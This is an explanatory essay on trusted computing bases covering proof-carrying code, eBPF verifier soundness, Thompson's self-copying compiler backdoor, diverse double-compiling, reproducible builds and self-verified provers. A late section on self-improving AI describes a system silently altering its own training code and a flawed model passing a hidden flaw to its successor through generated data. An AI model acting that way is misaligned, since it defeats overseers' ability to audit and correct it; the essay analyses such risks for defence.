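The later systems also relied on typing rules. A compiler for a language such as Java tracks the type of every value, for example whether it is a number or a pointer, but usually discards this information on the way to machine code. Typed assembly language keeps it by giving each register a type at each point in the program, so a type checker can confirm from the low-level code alone that the program never uses a number as a pointer. The types also supply many of the invariants that proofs about loops need. The consumer no longer has to trust the compiler, but still has to trust the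 type checker, the assembler and the typing rules. Under one of Necula's rules, if *x* points to a pair of values with types τ₁ and τ₂, then the memory at address *x* holds a value of type τ₁ and the memory at *x* + 1 holds one of type τ₂. People had proved sets of such rules sound on paper, mostly for simplified versions of the real systems.

Appel's reply was to remove both the condition generator and the typing rules from what the consumer trusts. In foundational proof-carrying code, the consumer's policy contains only the axioms of logic and arithmetic, a description of the processor, and a definition of safety. The description treats the registers *r* and the memory *m* as functions from numbers to numbers, and states for each instruction how the old state (*r*, *m*) relates to the new state (*r*′, *m*′). For an instruction that loads register *i* from the address in register *j* plus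 a constant *c*, the relation is

*r*′(*i*) = *m*(*r*(*j*) + *c*) and readable(*r*(*j*) + *c*),

with every other register and all of memory unchanged. The "readable" clause is the safety policy. A real processor would carry out a load from a forbidden address, but in the model the program has no next state and is stuck. A program is safe if, wherever the consumer loads it in memory, it can never reach a state that has no next state.

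The producer must now prove this directly about the list of numbers that makes up the machine code. Typing rules are still useful as lemmas, which the producer proves and sends with the code. A producer with a new programming language can therefore introduce new typing rules without the consumer having to trust them.

### What the small base cost

Appel and colleagues built a checker on this plan, with the trusted base of under 2,700 lines described earlier. SpecialJ, an older-style PCC system for Java, had a trusted base of 36,000 lines. Only 803 lines of the new base are C code. More than half of those read in the axioms and definitions, and 167 check the proof. The program uses no library functions and compiles to about 3,900 processor instructions, few enough for a patient person to compare with the source code, which would remove the need to trust the C compiler.

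The proofs became very large. Appel and colleagues tested the checker on a proof of 287,285 lines, which took about ten seconds to check on a 1 GHz computer. That proof established only lemmas for use in later proofs about programs. The team planned to have the checker verify the typing rules once and then apply them to many programs. This would make each program's proof much smaller but add 366 lines of C to the base.

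The mathematics was also hard, because the typing rules needed a precise account of what a type means in terms of raw memory. Appel's first account could not handle records whose fields change after creation, which are common in ordinary software.

Most of what must still be trusted is the description of the processor. A wrong entry in it threatens safety, but an omission does not, because a missing instruction counts as illegal and can at worst cause the checker to reject safe programs. Appel and colleagues suggest turning the description into a simulator and comparing its behavior with that of a real machine. This would be ordinary testing, but the description is much smaller and more stable than a condition generator.

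### The Linux eBPF verifier

eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, lets people run their own programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for networking and other purposes. Before such a program runs, the eBPF verifier has to establish that it accesses memory safely and finishes. Linux doesn't require the program to come with a proof, so the verifier has to establish this through its own analysis, which is large and complicated and runs in the most privileged part of the system.

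For each register, the verifier tracks the range of possible values and which bits are known. If a bug makes a range too narrow, the verifier may accept a program that reads or writes memory it shouldn't. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argued that the verifier had become a liability, both because of such bugs and because programs can call helper functions inside the kernel that bypass its checks. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) noted that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether the verifier was sound, and that its code changed a great deal with every release.

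Agni, a tool from 2023, automatically checks the code that tracks register values, but not the rest of the eBPF verifier. It translates this C code into logical formulas and tries to prove that the tracked values always include the real one. If no proof exists, Agni produces a small eBPF program that demonstrates the error. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that Agni's developers ran it on 16 versions of the Linux kernel, and that developers have since used its results to repair unsound operations. Because Agni works from the C code rather than a handwritten model, developers can run it again on each release.

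The verifier also rejects many safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − *u*. The second block can therefore end no later than

*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

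But the verifier doesn't track how the two quantities are related. It records only that the second block's start and length are each between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the block could end at 1,600 and rejects the program.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su brought proof-carrying code to this problem in *Prove It to the Kernel*, a paper for the SOSP conference in October 2025. In their system, the *eBPF Certificate Framework* (BCF), the verifier pauses when it gets stuck and writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the rule. Here the formula is

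0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800.

Linux sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. The solver returns the proof, a checker inside the kernel checks it, and the verifier continues with the new information. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes.

In November 2025 Sun sent the system to the Linux developers for comment. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) reports that the system allowed Linux to load 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver.

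Many of the 403 programs may share the same kinds of problem. Starovoitov (2025), who maintains this part of Linux, looked through many of the roughly 1,500 program files in Sun's collection and found that a lot of the failures were similar. Sun (2025) replied that the 512 programs were those left after removing duplicates, and that the verifier analyzed each one differently. But two programs can be analyzed differently and still fail for the same underlying reason.

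BCF makes the verifier more complete but can't make it sounder. The verifier still determines when a proof is needed and generates the formula to be proved, so Linux's safety depends on it as much as before, and now also depends on the proof checker. Sun tested the checker on the benchmark programs and on proofs from cvc5, and tools that look for memory errors found none. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe the checker formally, they found 13 bugs. Some rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted the proof's conclusion without checking it. Other bugs made the kernel access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such bugs to forge a certificate and get an unsafe program past the verifier.

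Sun's tests missed these bugs because cvc5, unlike an attacker, tries to produce valid proofs. Tests on valid proofs mostly show whether a checker accepts what it should, so testing its soundness requires invalid proofs, especially ones designed to fool it. Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with Keel, which loads the same programs and which they proved correct in Lean. The eBPF verifier is first on their list of what must still be trusted, because it still writes the formulas.

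Other projects would take over more of the verifier's job. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a talk proposal for a Linux conference in October 2026, describes a prototype that handles a subset of eBPF programs. A program outside the kernel works out all the invariants, and a restricted checker inside the kernel only confirms them. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) describes a system that infers types for eBPF programs and uses them as certificates, an approach close to typed assembly language.

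Run-time checks have become a stronger alternative to proofs since 1996. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) uses them to protect against soundness bugs in the verifier, and reports an average slowdown of 1.2% and a trusted code base 4.5 times smaller. When the checks slow a program so little, the main advantage of a proof is that it keeps an unsafe program from starting.

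### Who may change the policy and the checker

In Necula and Lee's protocol, the consumer alone sets the policy, and an operating system's policy has to change as the system does. Fink calls the policy a central design problem for eBPF because it has to describe every instruction and helper function, and keep up as Linux adds more. Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that new versions of Linux can and do break existing BPF programs, even though those programs don't carry proofs.

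Making proofs in advance can also lead Linux to reject safe programs. In Proof-Carrying BPF, a system related to BCF, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier to predict which formulas will need proofs, then stores those proofs in the program file. If the next release of Linux produces a different formula, the stored proof no longer matches and Linux rejects the program, even though it is still safe. BCF avoids this by generating proofs when the program loads, but then every machine that loads programs needs access to a solver.

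Some policy changes can come with their own proofs. Necula and Lee suggest that a producer could propose a new policy and the consumer could accept it after establishing that it implies some basic notion of safety. Foundational PCC does this for typing rules. The method works for policies that are stricter than the basic one or express it differently, but it can't justify a looser one. When Linux gains a new helper function, nothing in the old policy implies that programs may safely call it, so a person has to judge whether they may and write that into the policy.

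Replacing the checker is harder still. A new checker could arrive as proof-carrying code, but under a memory-safety policy its proof would show only that it stays within its own memory, so even a checker that accepted every proof could pass. The policy would have to require that the new checker accept only valid proofs, and the old checker would have to verify a proof of that. If the old checker had bugs like BCF's, an attacker could forge this proof too and get the consumer to install a checker the attacker chose.

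In practice, people install a new proof checker because they trust whoever released it, as with any other software, and often only a digital signature connects the file to that person. If a later release fixes a soundness bug, a consumer that kept its PCC files can run the corrected checker on them all to find which programs it should not have accepted.

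## Compilers that compile their own next version

Users run a new proof checker as machine code, so they also depend on the compiler that produced that code. A compiler is also a program, so an existing compiler, usually its own previous version, has to translate its source code into a binary, the file of machine code that runs. Building a tool with an earlier version of itself is called bootstrapping.

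Bootstrapping makes a compiler's earlier binaries part of its trusted computing base. Each binary is compiled by the one before it, so a fault in an early binary can reach all the later ones even if programmers have since rewritten every line of the source.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a harmless example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). C programmers write \n for the newline character. The C compiler's source, also written in C, handled this symbol with a rule that amounted to "for \n, return \n". The source did not contain the character's numerical code, which came from the binary that compiled the rule. When Thompson wanted to add \v, for a vertical tab, the existing compiler rejected a rule of the same form because its binary had no code for \v. He therefore wrote the number 11 into the source, compiled it and installed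 the result. After that, he could replace the number in the source with the circular rule, and every later binary would still contain it.

### Thompson's argument

An attacker can pass on a malicious change in the same way. Thompson's argument has four premises.

1. A compiler can recognize a particular program and translate it wrongly. Thompson's altered compiler recognized the Unix login program and added a second password that opened any account.
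2. A program can output a complete copy of itself, along with anything else it contains.
3. An altered compiler can therefore recognize the compiler's own source and insert both alterations, the one for the login program and the one for the compiler, into the new binary.
4. People build each new version of the compiler with the binary of the version before.

Once people are using an altered compiler binary, the attacker can remove every trace of the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler built with that binary will still contain them.

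Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force report. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to Karger and Schell's 1974 study of Multics, an earlier operating system. Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the attack stopped copying itself, but Thompson is not sure they ever realized what they had found.

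Criminals used a simpler version of this attack in 2015, when they persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, that added malicious code to the apps they built. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps. The counterfeit did not copy itself into later versions of Xcode, but developers still could not have found the malicious code by reading their own source.

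Thompson's argument implies that inspecting source is not enough to establish what a program does, and that recompiling clean source with an altered compiler doesn't help. Likewise, a proof that a compiler's source is correct doesn't establish that its binary is correct until somebody connects the proof to the binary.

Thompson's moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," goes further than the argument supports. Someone could find the alterations by reading the binary's machine code, although a modern compiler has too much of it for this to be practical. The alterations also survive only if they recognize each new version of the compiler, so a large enough rewrite could defeat them. Wheeler warns that an attacker can reduce this risk by planting several alterations. The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge because it describes a habit, and people can build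 a compiler with something other than its predecessor.

### Diverse double-compiling

The obvious test is to have the compiler rebuild itself. Let *A* be the compiler binary in use and *s* its published source, and write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. An honest compiler that was built from its own source by itself will give

c(*s*, *A*) = *A*.

A compiler with Thompson's alterations also passes this test, because it reinserts them when it compiles itself. The test is still worth running first, since a compiler that can't reproduce itself in the ordinary way will not match the result of a more complicated process.

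Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, adds an unrelated second compiler, *T*. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998.

1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, which gives *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If the two files are identical, then *A* does what *s* prescribes, as long as Wheeler's assumptions hold.

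People often object that two different compilers never produce the same binary. Wheeler agrees, and the method doesn't need them to. *B* and an honest *A* are different files, and may even be for different processors. But both are translations of the same program, *s*, so they should behave in the same way, just as two correct translations of a program that adds 2 and 2 will both print 4. In step 2 the input is *s*, so

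c(*s*, *B*) = c(*s*, *A*) = *A*.

If *A* contains an alteration that is not in *s*, *C* will differ from *A*, because *A* never runs during the three steps and so cannot copy the alteration into *C*.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2005 conference paper, covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. His 2009 dissertation extends the method to new versions compiled by an older version. The tester compiles the older version's source with *T*, then compiles the new version's source with the result. Someone has to inspect both sources, because an attacker could put the alteration into the source of version 2, remove it from the source of version 3, and compile version 3 with version 2. Anyone who read only the sources of versions 1 and 3 would find nothing. Wheeler recommends repeating the test on every release.

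### Why the proof goes through

Wheeler stated the assumptions in formal logic and used an automatic theorem prover to find the proofs. In the main proof, *T* translates *s* correctly, so *B* behaves as *s* prescribes. Because *s* prescribes a compiler that can translate *s* correctly, *C* also behaves as *s* prescribes. If *A* is identical to *C*, then *A* behaves as *s* prescribes too.

This proof shows that the test is sound. A second proof shows that an honest *A*, built the way its makers claim, will pass, which is a limited form of completeness. Only the second proof requires the compiler to be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that puts the current time into its output may therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't cause a false pass.

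Both proofs depend on *T* translating the source correctly. *T* can be slow, lack most features, or even be malicious towards other programs, as long as none of this affects the result. The tester also has to trust the program that compares the files and the machine everything runs on. Wheeler suggests using an isolated machine.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains a back door, the binary will too, and the test will still pass. The result can support a safety case only if people have inspected the source, which they can do with ordinary methods.

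The hardest assumption to justify is that *T* does not share *A*'s hidden alteration. The test would falsely pass only if *T* altered *B* so that *C* matched the corrupted *A* byte for byte. Wheeler describes ways to make this unlikely, such as choosing a compiler from a different company, one much older than *A*, or one the tester has written and kept secret. The attacker has to act before knowing which compiler the tester will choose.

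In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs for the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Critics might cite this against Wheeler's test. He replies that the experiment measured accidental errors over a million inputs, while the only input that matters in his test is the compiler's source. He adds that nobody writes a self-copying alteration by accident, and two people would not accidentally write the same one. This is convincing for sabotage but less so for ordinary bugs. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could mistranslate *s* in the same way, and that the test would then miss the error.

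*T* could also have been corrupted at some point in its history, and a third compiler used to test it would need checking too. But each added compiler is another one that the attacker must have corrupted to avoid detection. Switching to *T* for all work would not have this benefit, because people would then depend on *T* as completely as they had depended on *A*.

### What Wheeler's demonstrations found

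Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match, but neither cause was malicious. A bug made tcc, when compiled by itself, produce longer but equivalent forms of some instructions. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the files were identical.

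The next test used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves exactly. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the correct compiler's binary but not the corrupted one's, and the differing lines showed that the corrupted compiler checked for a login program.

Finally, Wheeler tested GCC, which people use to build much of the world's software, with Intel's C compiler as *T*. The first comparison failed here too. According to GCC's documentation, the build process rebuilt the whole compiler, but it actually copied one library from an earlier stage, so the resulting binary mixed the work of two compilers. After Wheeler forced a full rebuild, all the files matched.

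These results show that the method works on a large compiler and can catch a planted alteration in a small one. They don't show that any copy of GCC in public use was free of such alterations. Wheeler tried to test the copy shipped with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not kept enough information about how it built that copy, so he built a new one for the experiment. Every mismatch apart from the planted one was a false alarm, and tracing the false alarm in GCC took a long time.

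### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds remove obstacles like Fedora's missing records. Cascadian (2019), in *Reproducible Toolchains For The Win!*, quotes the standard definition that a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. Developers mostly have to eliminate trivial differences, such as dates inside files and lists in random order.

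Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, no longer lets a new package into "testing", the collection from which it makes its next release, unless the package can be reproduced (*bits from the release team*, May 2026). Debian also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, the release team wrote that it expected some exceptions and told maintainers how to request them. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes the server that monitors the packages Debian distributes and tries to rebuild them. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, the server was reproducing more than 98% of the builds for Debian 14, with 23,728 good packages.

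Independent rebuilding can expose an attacker who has broken into one build machine, as happened to the software company SolarWinds, because other machines will produce a different file. But if all the machines share an altered compiler, they will all produce the same altered file. Because of this common-cause failure, 23,728 matching packages are no evidence that the compiler is unaltered. Diverse double-compiling addresses this problem, but it needs reproducible builds.

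### A seed small enough to read

Another approach is to build everything from a tiny program, called a seed, instead of relying on large existing compiler binaries. Guix, a Linux distribution, once started from about 250 MB of binaries, which its developers called "practically non-auditable". In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reported that more than 22,000 packages were now ultimately built from a 357-byte program.

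The hex0 program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips comments, and writes each pair as one byte. Its own source is written in this format. For example, the digits 58 encode a complete one-byte processor instruction, and a comment next to them explains what it does. Because the digits match the binary exactly, anyone who has read this source has also read the binary. Guix therefore treats the 357-byte binary as source.

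Guix starts from hex0 and builds a series of slightly more capable tools, up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which includes a better C compiler. Mes builds tcc, and tcc builds GCC 2.95.3, a version from around 2001. Guix then uses that version to work up to newer ones. It can't go straight to a recent version because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

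The 357-byte figure leaves out much of the trusted computing base. In 2023 the first build steps still ran under a prebuilt 25 MiB binary of the Guile language interpreter, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The steps also ran on an existing Linux kernel, and the process worked only on x86 processors. Guix's developers acknowledged these gaps and were working on some of them. A small seed also doesn't reduce the amount of source to inspect, because a back door in the source of any later stage would pass to everything built after it.

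People have also checked part of this chain by compiling it with different compilers. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that three distributions, Guix, Debian and Nix, started from three different versions of GCC and produced identical binaries of Mes. A later build that started from tcc also matched. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling by anyone but him. He points out that it adds only limited confidence, because the first three builds all used GCC and the distributions share many other components, including the Linux kernel.

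### Reproducible builds for AI systems that improve themselves

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes extending reproducible builds to AI. The training code, data and settings take the place of source code, and the weights take the place of the binary. Anyone who repeats the training from the declared inputs should get exactly the same weights.

Two of Hatta's seven requirements are specifically about self-improvement. First, the developer must keep a signed, append-only log of every modification the system makes to itself. The log must include each saved set of weights, each change the system makes to its training code, and each dataset it generates or selects for its own use. Second, each modification must preserve reproducibility, so that other people can repeat the results of the changed training code. Hatta calls the second requirement a research target and doubts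 that any existing design meets it.

The log would be much weaker without the second requirement. A signature can show that nobody has edited an old entry, but not that the log is complete. If the system changed its training code without logging the change, a rebuild from the log would normally produce different weights, revealing that something was missing. This check would no longer work after a modification that broke reproducibility.

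Repeating a large training run exactly is difficult, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A training run adds enormous quantities of numbers on many chips at once, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first, the type of chip, and the software version. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny difference carries forward and can grow.

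Hatta argues that this is an engineering problem, and cites a project that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. For models already in use, the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small language model by fixing the order of the additions, which reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. Another team, SGLang, cut that loss to about 34%. But someone who wants to verify a model's training has to pay for the training again, and often can't legally get the data. Hatta accepts that most organizations can't afford to fully reproduce a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and repeating only samples of larger training runs.

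Hatta would allow a stated numerical tolerance where exact repetition is impractical. A tolerance loses the main strength of Wheeler's test, which is that two files either match or they don't. Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that differences are harmless if an adversary might have chosen them.

Even an exact match would not make a model safe. When a compiler binary matches its source, people can learn what the compiler does by reading the source. A model's declared inputs may include billions of documents, and nobody can predict the model's behavior by reading them. If someone has planted malicious examples in the data, a faithful rebuild will reproduce their effects. A self-improving system could also become more dangerous with every modification while meeting both of Hatta's requirements.

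Rebuilding is least informative when one model helps to train the next. If a model with a hidden flaw writes training data that transmits the flaw to its successor, a rebuild that uses the same model or the logged data will reproduce the flaw rather than reveal it. Thompson's compiler passes the test of rebuilding itself for the same reason. Diverse double-compiling would have an unrelated second model write the data instead. But a compiler's source determines what the compiler should output, while nothing determines exactly which training examples a model should write. Two sound models would write different examples and lead to different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of a flaw in either.

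## Checkers and compilers that have been proved correct, including by themselves

Rebuilding a compiler can show that its binary matches its source, but not that the source is correct. For that, someone must prove that the compiler translates every program correctly. A proof of that size needs a proof checker, which may also have bugs. Researchers have therefore tried to prove proof checkers correct, sometimes using the checker itself.

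People use "self-verified" loosely for several results. It can mean that someone proved a checker sound in a different proof assistant, so the checker verified nothing itself and we have to trust the other system instead. It can also mean that a checker accepted a proof of its own soundness. For compilers, it usually means that someone proved that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates, and then had it translate itself.

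A checker's acceptance of its own soundness proof is worth very little by itself. Consider a checker that consists of one line:

accept(*x*) = yes

A checker that accepts every alleged proof will accept any alleged proof of its own soundness. A sound checker would also accept a correct proof of its own soundness, so acceptance doesn't show whether a checker is sound. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, compares asking a checker to verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" A rejection would be more informative, and people who try to write such a proof may find bugs while working out why each part of the checker is right.

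### Milawa's eleven levels

Davis's solution was to have a simple checker check the proof about a complicated one. Davis built the theorem prover Milawa this way, imitating ACL2, an older prover used to verify processors and other hardware. ACL2 finds many proof steps automatically but has no small kernel, and Davis lists about 40 reasoning errors that its developers fixed between 1998 and 2009.

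Milawa's Level 1 checker is about 800 lines of Lisp. It reads a proof as a tree of steps and confirms that each step follows one of the logic's basic rules. For example, one rule derives *A* ∨ *B* ("*A* or *B*") from *B*, and its function checks little more than that the two formulas have the right shape. Davis argues on paper that the axioms are true and that the rules derive only true formulas from true ones. Readers can then compare the code with the rules.

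Proofs made of such small steps are very long. Even swapping the two sides of an "or" takes some work:

1. *A* ∨ *B* (given)
2. ¬*A* ∨ *A* (a basic rule: "not *A*, or *A*")
3. *B* ∨ *A* (from 1 and 2, by a rule that combines *A* ∨ *B* and ¬*A* ∨ *C* into *B* ∨ *C*)

The Level 2 checker accepts everything that Level 1 does. It also accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts, one of which replaces eight Level 1 steps.

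Before Milawa's kernel switches to a new checker, it requires a proof of what Davis calls the fidelity claim:

for every *x* that the new checker accepts, there is a proof *p* that Level 1 accepts and that has the same conclusion as *x*.

The checker currently in use has to accept this proof. Level 1 therefore checked the fidelity claim for Level 2, Level 2 checked it for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. In each case, the claim was that everything the new level accepts has a Level 1 proof. Suppose Level 1 proves only true statements. Then the claim for Level 2 is true, because Level 1 accepted a proof of it. Everything Level 2 accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof, including the claim for Level 3, so that claim is also true. The same reasoning continues up to Level 11. Nobody has written out Level 1 proofs of the later claims, but by this reasoning they must exist.

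Davis needed the intermediate levels because a direct Level 1 proof about Level 11 would have been far too large for any available computer. For one theorem about Milawa's own code, the table gives the size of the proof written for each level. Sizes are counted in pairs, the cells from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the sample proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
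|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules | Ran out of memory | – |
| 2 | Shortcuts for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 524 minutes |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions such as "if" | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 4 | Groundwork for goals written as lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | Records of why two expressions are equal | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 6 | The core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
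| 7 | Full case splitting, with simplification | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 8 | Records of how one expression turns into an equal one | 171 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | Rewriting with rules that always apply | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | Rewriting with rules that apply under conditions | 58 | 8 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods, such as induction | 27 | 3 minutes |

Davis used Milawa's full set of methods to find the proofs, before there was any reason to trust those methods, and had the program write out each proof in steps that the right level could check. As in proof-carrying code, a bug in the search could not get a bad proof accepted. Some proofs were unmanageable at first. One attempt at the proof about case splitting reached 78 billion pairs, which Davis reduced to 759 million by moving a repeated case distinction into its own function. The full set of proofs covers 13,563 theorems and takes up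 8.4 GB.

Milawa therefore shows how to upgrade a verifier without adding to what people have to trust, because Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with enough time and memory. This also rules out a new checker that relies on a new axiom, because Level 1 couldn't prove the results. An upgrade can't repair Level 1 either, because a checker that can prove something false may also accept a false fidelity claim. Users can replace the checker but can't redefine the kernel's own functions, so the switching procedure never changes.

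The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel afterwards runs a Lisp program with the same definition. Davis kept the logic very close to Lisp so that the two would match, but a fault in the Lisp system or the hardware could still make them differ. To guard against this, Davis checked all the proofs on four computers with four different Lisp systems. Eleven combinations of computer and Lisp system finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. Others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. All four computers had Intel or AMD processors, which share an instruction set, although an earlier version of the proofs had also passed on a Sun machine with a different kind of processor.

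### Extending the proof to machine code

Six years later, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) replaced much of this testing with proof. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant with a small kernel and a stronger logic than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that Milawa's 1,700-line kernel follows that logic, and that the runtime executes the kernel correctly.

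Proving the last claim would have been impractical for an ordinary Lisp system, which has many megabytes of source code. Davis and Myreen therefore wrote their own Lisp system, Jitawa. It consists of about 8,200 verified machine instructions, and a small unverified program starts it. Milawa's new checkers must run at full speed, so Jitawa translates functions into machine code while it runs. The proof therefore also covers a small compiler.

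The final theorem states that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true in Milawa's logic. A program that always stopped immediately with an error message would also satisfy this theorem. Davis and Myreen showed that Milawa is not such a program by running it through all its levels on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp system.

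The proof uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. A table of built-in functions lacked an entry, and the kernel accepted some definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen see no way to derive a false statement from either. But both bugs appear in the printed text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them. The kernel had been written to be obviously correct, and the argument for trusting Milawa had depended entirely on people reviewing that code.

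This part of the work is a proof in another system, HOL4, so anyone who doubts it can still question HOL4, the software and hardware that ran it, the formal description of the processor, the operating system, or the definition of a true formula. Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years, and Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder, because its logic is stronger and its runtime more elaborate.

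### CakeML

CakeML is a version of ML, the family of programming languages in which many proof assistants are written. Its developers proved its compiler correct in HOL4 and then had the compiler translate itself inside HOL4. The CakeML website outlines the method.

1. The developers write the compiler as a mathematical function *f* in HOL4. They prove that, for every program *p*, the machine code *f*(*p*) behaves only in ways that *p* allows.
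2. A tool turns *f* into a CakeML program *s* and proves that *s* computes *f*.
3. HOL4 works out the value of *f*(*s*) by logical steps. The result is a particular sequence of bytes *b*, together with a theorem that *f*(*s*) = *b*.

The bytes *b* behave as *s* allows (step 1), and *s* computes *f* (step 2). Therefore *b* is a working copy of the compiler, and the theorem is about the file that people download and run.

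CompCert's theorem doesn't cover the tools that build CompCert itself. No existing compiler translates the CakeML compiler's source, so an alteration like Thompson's has no earlier compiler binary from which to copy itself. An attacker could still corrupt HOL4, which is itself a compiled program.

The compiler now passes each program through eight intermediate languages and produces code for six types of processor. Researchers have also built verified compilers for other languages on top of it. CakeML's *Publications* lists two from 2026, one for Scheme and one for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. The Dafny project also verified a condition generator, a kind of program that users of early proof-carrying code systems had to trust.

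### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light is a proof assistant with a kernel of only about 400 lines. In 2006, John Harrison used it to prove two theorems about a model of that kernel. According to Davis and Myreen, neither is quite the theorem people would want. With an extra axiom added to HOL Light's logic, he proved the ordinary logic consistent. Without it, he proved consistency only for a weaker logic that lacked one of the usual axioms, which Davis identifies as the axiom of infinity. That axiom provides an infinite set.

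Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent logic of this strength from proving its own consistency, so Harrison could not have closed the gap with more effort. His results are still useful, because an error in the kernel's rules that allowed a contradiction would probably have made the proofs impossible to complete. But his model left out how the kernel adds new definitions, and it described the kernel's OCaml code without a proof that OCaml runs it correctly.

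Candle supplies both missing parts. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) report a HOL4 proof that covers the whole system down to its machine code. The theorem states that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light.

In provers of this kind, a theorem is a protected type of data that only the kernel can create. Candle's users can enter any program, and the CakeML compiler translates it immediately. The proof therefore had to show that no such program can create a theorem without going through the kernel. It also had to cover the compiler, because the compiler is part of the running prover.

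"Exports" here refers only to output on a special channel that the kernel controls, so the theorem doesn't cover everything that appears on the screen. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that users have to call a particular function to print a theorem on this channel. By default, though, this output goes to the same place as ordinary printed text, so a program could print a false statement that looked like a theorem, much as one of Philipp's damaged checkers printed "verified" on every rejection. Users can avoid this confusion by editing a C file to redirect the channel and rebuilding the program.

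People still have to trust that C file, the C compiler that builds it, the operating system and the hardware. They also have to trust HOL4 and the formal definitions that give the theorem its meaning. HOL4 and Candle use nearly the same logic, so the proof that this logic is sound has to assume a sufficiently strong set theory. If higher-order logic were inconsistent, a proof in HOL4 would be no help.

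Candle's developers have since upgraded its kernel by a different route from Milawa's. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues added a function that makes calculations inside proofs much faster. They extended the soundness proof in HOL4 to cover the new kernel, rather than having Candle check the change. This route can also repair a faulty kernel, but people have to update an outside proof each time. The team then copied the function into HOL4's own kernel with minor changes. The proof about Candle doesn't cover that copy, so any later proof about Candle that used it would depend on an unverified variant of the code being checked.

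### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean have larger and more complicated logics than HOL Light. Researchers have worked on verifying their kernels, but unlike Candle, neither kernel has been verified down to machine code.

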